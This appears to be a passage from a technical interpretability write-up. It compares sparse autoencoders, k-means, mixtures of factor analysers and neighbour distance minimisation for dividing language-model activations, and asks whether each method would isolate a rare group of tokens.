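Going from six directions to seven for the ring lowers the error over all tokens by $0.0011r^2$, and going from seven to eight lowers it by $0.0007r^2$. A direction for a separate group on 0.1% of tokens, at the same distance, would lower it by $0.001r^2$, so the ring would get seven directions before the group got its first. For a group that appears on one token in 100,000, the ring would get about 32 first. With thousands of common features, the size of the dictionary could easily determine whether a rare group gets a direction.

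A cluster that makes up 0.1% of tokens is probably not too rare for an SAE to learn, since the GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs learned one for weekday names, which are probably rarer. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday from 574,217 web documents, or about one per 12 documents. Their count may leave out some weekday names, but these names still probably make up well under 0.1% of tokens.

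Weekday names are an easy case, though, because the same seven words produce similar activations every time. Activations grouped by a behaviour rather than a word may be more varied and lie closer to ordinary activations. Where massive activations dominate PC1, the learned features may also differ between training runs, which would make the clusters less reliable.

### A Gaussian for each region

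K-means divides the activations more directly, by assigning each one to its nearest centre. In an informal 2025 test on activations of 512 numbers, k-means explained 72–87% of the variance, by a corrected calculation. That was comparable to basic SAEs but less than better ones. Explaining most of the variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features, since k-means can do it without any features. The score may also be a poor measure of k-means, since massive activations can inflate it as they do for SAEs.

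K-means describes only where a region is. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a mixture of factor analysers, which also describes how the activations vary inside each region. An activation in region $k$ is

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, $W_k$ contains $R$ directions of local variation, $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector of length $R$, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a separate variance for each coordinate. The noise variances form a diagonal matrix $\Psi$, which all the regions share. Each region is therefore a Gaussian with covariance $W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$, and the whole distribution is

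$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid \mu_k,\; W_kW_k^\top+\Psi\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the region's share of the activations.

The columns of $W_k$ are much like the leading principal components of one region. As with PCA, the space they span has a clear meaning, but the individual directions can be rotated within it without changing the fit. Restricting each region to a few directions also greatly reduces the number of parameters. A full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, while ten directions need about 41,000 numbers.

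Shafran and colleagues fitted the model as follows:

1. Run k-means on a random sample of 4 million activations and use its centres as the initial $\mu_k$.
2. Give every region the same weight, start $W_k$ at random values and set $\Psi$ to the identity matrix.
3. Adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to raise the likelihood of 100 million activations.

They divided activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Narrow regions were more common in Gemma and broad ones in Llama. Concepts often spanned several regions, and 61% of the regions they checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

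K-means with the same number of centres left 1.3 to 1.5 times as much squared error as the mixture, so the local directions captured a useful part of the variation. In Shafran and colleagues' table, the mixture with 32,000 regions had lower error than the SAE in two of the four layers, although they write that SAEs had lower error in every setting.

The mixture also seemed much easier to interpret. On average, annotators could interpret parts that made up 96% of its reconstructions by size, compared with 29% for SAEs, but the tests were different. A judge decided whether an SAE feature's existing description matched the context. For the mixture's local variation, annotators decided whether the nearest activations in the same region had something in common that the furthest ones lacked. An SAE feature with a poor description would fail even if the feature was meaningful.

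### Locating and steering with regions

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that holds a particular fact. Three of its four tasks concern the continent, country or language associated with a named entity, and the fourth concerns a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For the mixture and the SAEs, a training step with labelled examples selects the useful parts, so the test isn't fully unsupervised. The last column shows results for a method that learns a subspace for the task directly from labels.

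| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Learned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
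| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs on every task and PCA on all but one. The comparison with the SAEs somewhat favored the mixture, because Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's training examples and reported results from the best settings.

It is also unclear how much the regions contributed. A single factor analyser for the whole space did as well as the mixture on the continent, country and language tasks, but scored only about 35% on multiple choice in both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But PCA doesn't use regions either, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3% on multiple choice. The single factor analyser may have done poorly because it had only as many directions as one region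 of the mixture.

To test steering, Shafran and colleagues moved the last activation of the text "I think that" part of the way to a region's centre, replacing $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$. They tried 15 values of $\alpha$ and had a language model rate the output for fluency and match to the region's description. For SAE features, they did the same but added each feature's direction instead. On Gemma, the median combined score was about twice as high for the mixture as for SAEs. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, although the mixture did worse at layer 8. The mixture's text was less fluent in every case, and prompting and a supervised steering method both did better than the mixture and SAEs.

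The test used randomly chosen regions and features, each with its own description. This shows that a typical region's centre steers well towards whatever the region represents, but not that a concept chosen in advance will have a region.

The centres may work well because each is an average of real activations, which may also be why differences between averages steered better than classifiers. Simply adding the centre to the activation, as people do with SAE directions, cut the average score in one test from 0.24 to 0.12.

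### A region for one token in a thousand

With 100 million activations, a 0.1% group has 100,000 members, plenty to estimate a centre and a few directions. Whether it gets its own region depends on how far it is from the others relative to the noise. Suppose the model has a region for the group and a region for everything else, with noise variance $\psi$ along the line between their centres. An activation at the group's centre belongs to the group's region with log-odds

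$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{\delta^2}{2\psi}.$$

For $p=0.001$, $\delta=6$ and $\psi=1$, this is about 11, so the assignment is almost certain. The likelihood therefore strongly favours a separate region, even though the group adds less than 4% to the variance along its direction. The mixture has an advantage in this case over methods that minimise squared error.

The model can lose this advantage if each region has too few directions. In the earlier example, a hundred other directions had variance 100. A region with ten local directions can represent only ten of them, so the model treats the variance in the other 90 as noise. If that variance is spread evenly over the coordinates, it raises $\psi$ to about 3.2. The log-odds then fall below zero, and the model gives an activation at the group's centre only about a 22% chance of belonging to the group. Many regions would reduce the problem, because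 different regions could cover different parts of those strong directions.

Starting from k-means may also make rare groups harder to find. In the same example, giving the group its own centre lowers the average squared error by about 0.036, while splitting an ordinary region of the same size in half along a direction of variance 100 lowers it by about 0.064. K-means would therefore split many ordinary regions before separating the group. Gradient descent could later move a centre to the group, but this isn't guaranteed.

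Shafran and colleagues also tried using random activations as the initial centres. With 1,000 regions, the chance that at least one centre starts inside a group containing 0.1% of the activations is about 63%, and with 8,000 it is nearly 100%. Random initialisation converged slightly faster than k-means initialisation, but it ended with a lower likelihood and was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution.

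If the group doesn't get its own region, the division may still make it easier to find. Suppose all its members fall into a larger region that holds 1% of the tokens, where they make up 10% of the region. If the group is offset by six standard deviations, the variance along its direction rises from 1.04 over all tokens to 4.24 within the region, and the excess kurtosis rises from 1.2 to about 3. Running PCA or projection pursuit on each region separately could reveal the group. The region's ordinary members should also vary less than the whole data set does, which leaves fewer strong directions to obscure the group.

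Too many regions, on the other hand, can split up a small group. With 32,000 regions, the average region holds about 0.003% of the tokens, so a group containing 0.1% of them could be spread over more than 30 regions. An analyst would have to recognise that those regions belong together, perhaps from the distances between their centres.

Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the model can fail on rare activations, because it may assign them to the nearest region even when no region fits them well. Adding regions covers more of the training data but does not guarantee a good fit for activations absent from it. The resulting high error might help identify outliers, although massive activations and other known oddities would probably raise it too. In their tests on language models, Shafran and colleagues did not plant a group of known size and measure how often the mixture isolated it.

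### Dividing the dimensions instead

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, keep all the inputs together and divide the dimensions among subspaces. They suggest that a model stores something like variables, such as the previous word or the current topic. Each variable can take many values, but only one at a time.

In a three-dimensional activation space, one variable might occupy a plane and another the remaining axis. If the first variable has three possible values, each along its own line in the plane, then projecting the activations onto that plane puts every point on one of three lines, so most points have a close neighbour. Projecting onto a plane that mixes the two variables spreads the points over its whole area, so neighbours are further apart.

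Neighbour distance minimisation uses this difference. It rotates every activation $h_n$ with a matrix $R$, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjusts $R$ to solve

$$\min_R\;\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\left|\hat h_n^{(s)}-\hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right| \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I.$$

Here $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the rotated activation in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour within that block.

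The search starts with small blocks of equal size. At intervals, it estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks, merges pairs that exceed a threshold, and continues to adjust $R$. It stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

Huang and Hahn explain the objective in terms of entropy. Shorter distances between neighbours generally mean lower entropy within each block, while rotation leaves the entropy of the whole activation unchanged. Lowering the sum of the block entropies therefore reduces the dependence between blocks. The method is close to ICA with blocks in place of single axes, but it doesn't whiten the activations first, so distances along high-variance directions have more influence on the result. The separability index of Engels and colleagues measures the same kind of dependence within one plane.

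In small artificial networks with known groups of features, the method recovered the groups exactly or almost exactly. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used circuits that other researchers had already identified. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

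Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the order of the names or the starting year, then replaced one subspace at a time with its value from the changed prompt and ran the rest of the model. If the information is stored in one subspace, replacing that subspace should have nearly all the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 when one subspace has all the effect. The table gives averages over five such tests, each scored with and without adjustments for the size and variance of the subspaces.

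| How the space was divided | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE directions | 0.56 |
| Principal components, strongest in the smallest subspaces | 0.38 |
| Principal components, weakest in the smallest subspaces | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

The SAE clusters came from a version of Engels and colleagues' method. The score of 0.71 for dividing the activations came from the best of 24 settings, chosen on these same tests, and the worst setting scored 0.52. Fitting the division to a different collection of text lowered the best score to about 0.61. Dividing the activations clearly beats PCA, but its lead over SAE clusters depends on the settings and the data.

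The detailed results for two of the tests are some of the most direct evidence that variance is a poor guide to what a model uses. When Huang and Hahn changed the starting year, one 64-dimensional subspace held less than 4% of the variance, but replacing it had about two-thirds of the total effect on the answer, summed over all the subspaces. The two subspaces with the most variance together held about 40% of the variance and had about 4% of the effect.

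When the space was divided by principal components, the 32 strongest accounted for 78% of the variance but only 4% of the total effect of swapping the order of the names. The 192 weakest accounted for about 2% of the variance and 28% of the effect. Per dimension, the weak components had slightly more effect than the strong ones. The replacement values came from real prompts, so these effects are unlikely to come from pushing the activations outside their normal range. Keeping only the strongest components would have discarded most of the information about which name came first.

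Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B on prompts that contradicted a known fact, for example by stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen, one 256-dimensional subspace affected the model's use of the fact it had learned, and a separate 64-dimensional one affected its use of the false statement in the prompt. Nobody has worked out the full circuits for this behaviour, so it is less certain what the subspaces do.

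### Rare groups inside a shared subspace

Huang and Hahn say their division is not yet fine enough. In GPT-2, the method starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and can only merge them, so the 768 dimensions can form at most 24 subspaces. The best setting gave 11 to 13 per layer. They expect that a variable with only a few values, such as sentiment, may occupy a much smaller subspace than the method can produce.

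A group making up 0.1% of the activations would be very unlikely to get its own subspace. The method adjusts the rotation in batches of 128 activations, so only about one batch in eight contains a member of the group, and the other activations determine nearly all of the objective. If the group is an unusual value of a common variable, such as a rare topic, it will probably share that variable's subspace. The method does little to keep the group within one subspace if it has a separate direction.

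The division could still help a later search. With a million samples, noise can produce a false excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in 768 dimensions, but only about 0.004 in 64. A group containing 0.1% of the samples, six standard deviations from the rest, has an excess kurtosis of about 1.2. That is only twice the false value in the full space, but about 300 times the false value in a 64-dimensional subspace. If the group's direction were split evenly between two subspaces, its excess kurtosis in each would fall to about 0.3, still far above 0.004.

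This procedure would keep the low-variance dimensions that PCA drops and search each subspace in turn. Huang and Hahn did not search for rare groups within their subspaces. A direct test would be to plant a group of known size in a model's training data and compare the search results with and without dividing the activations.
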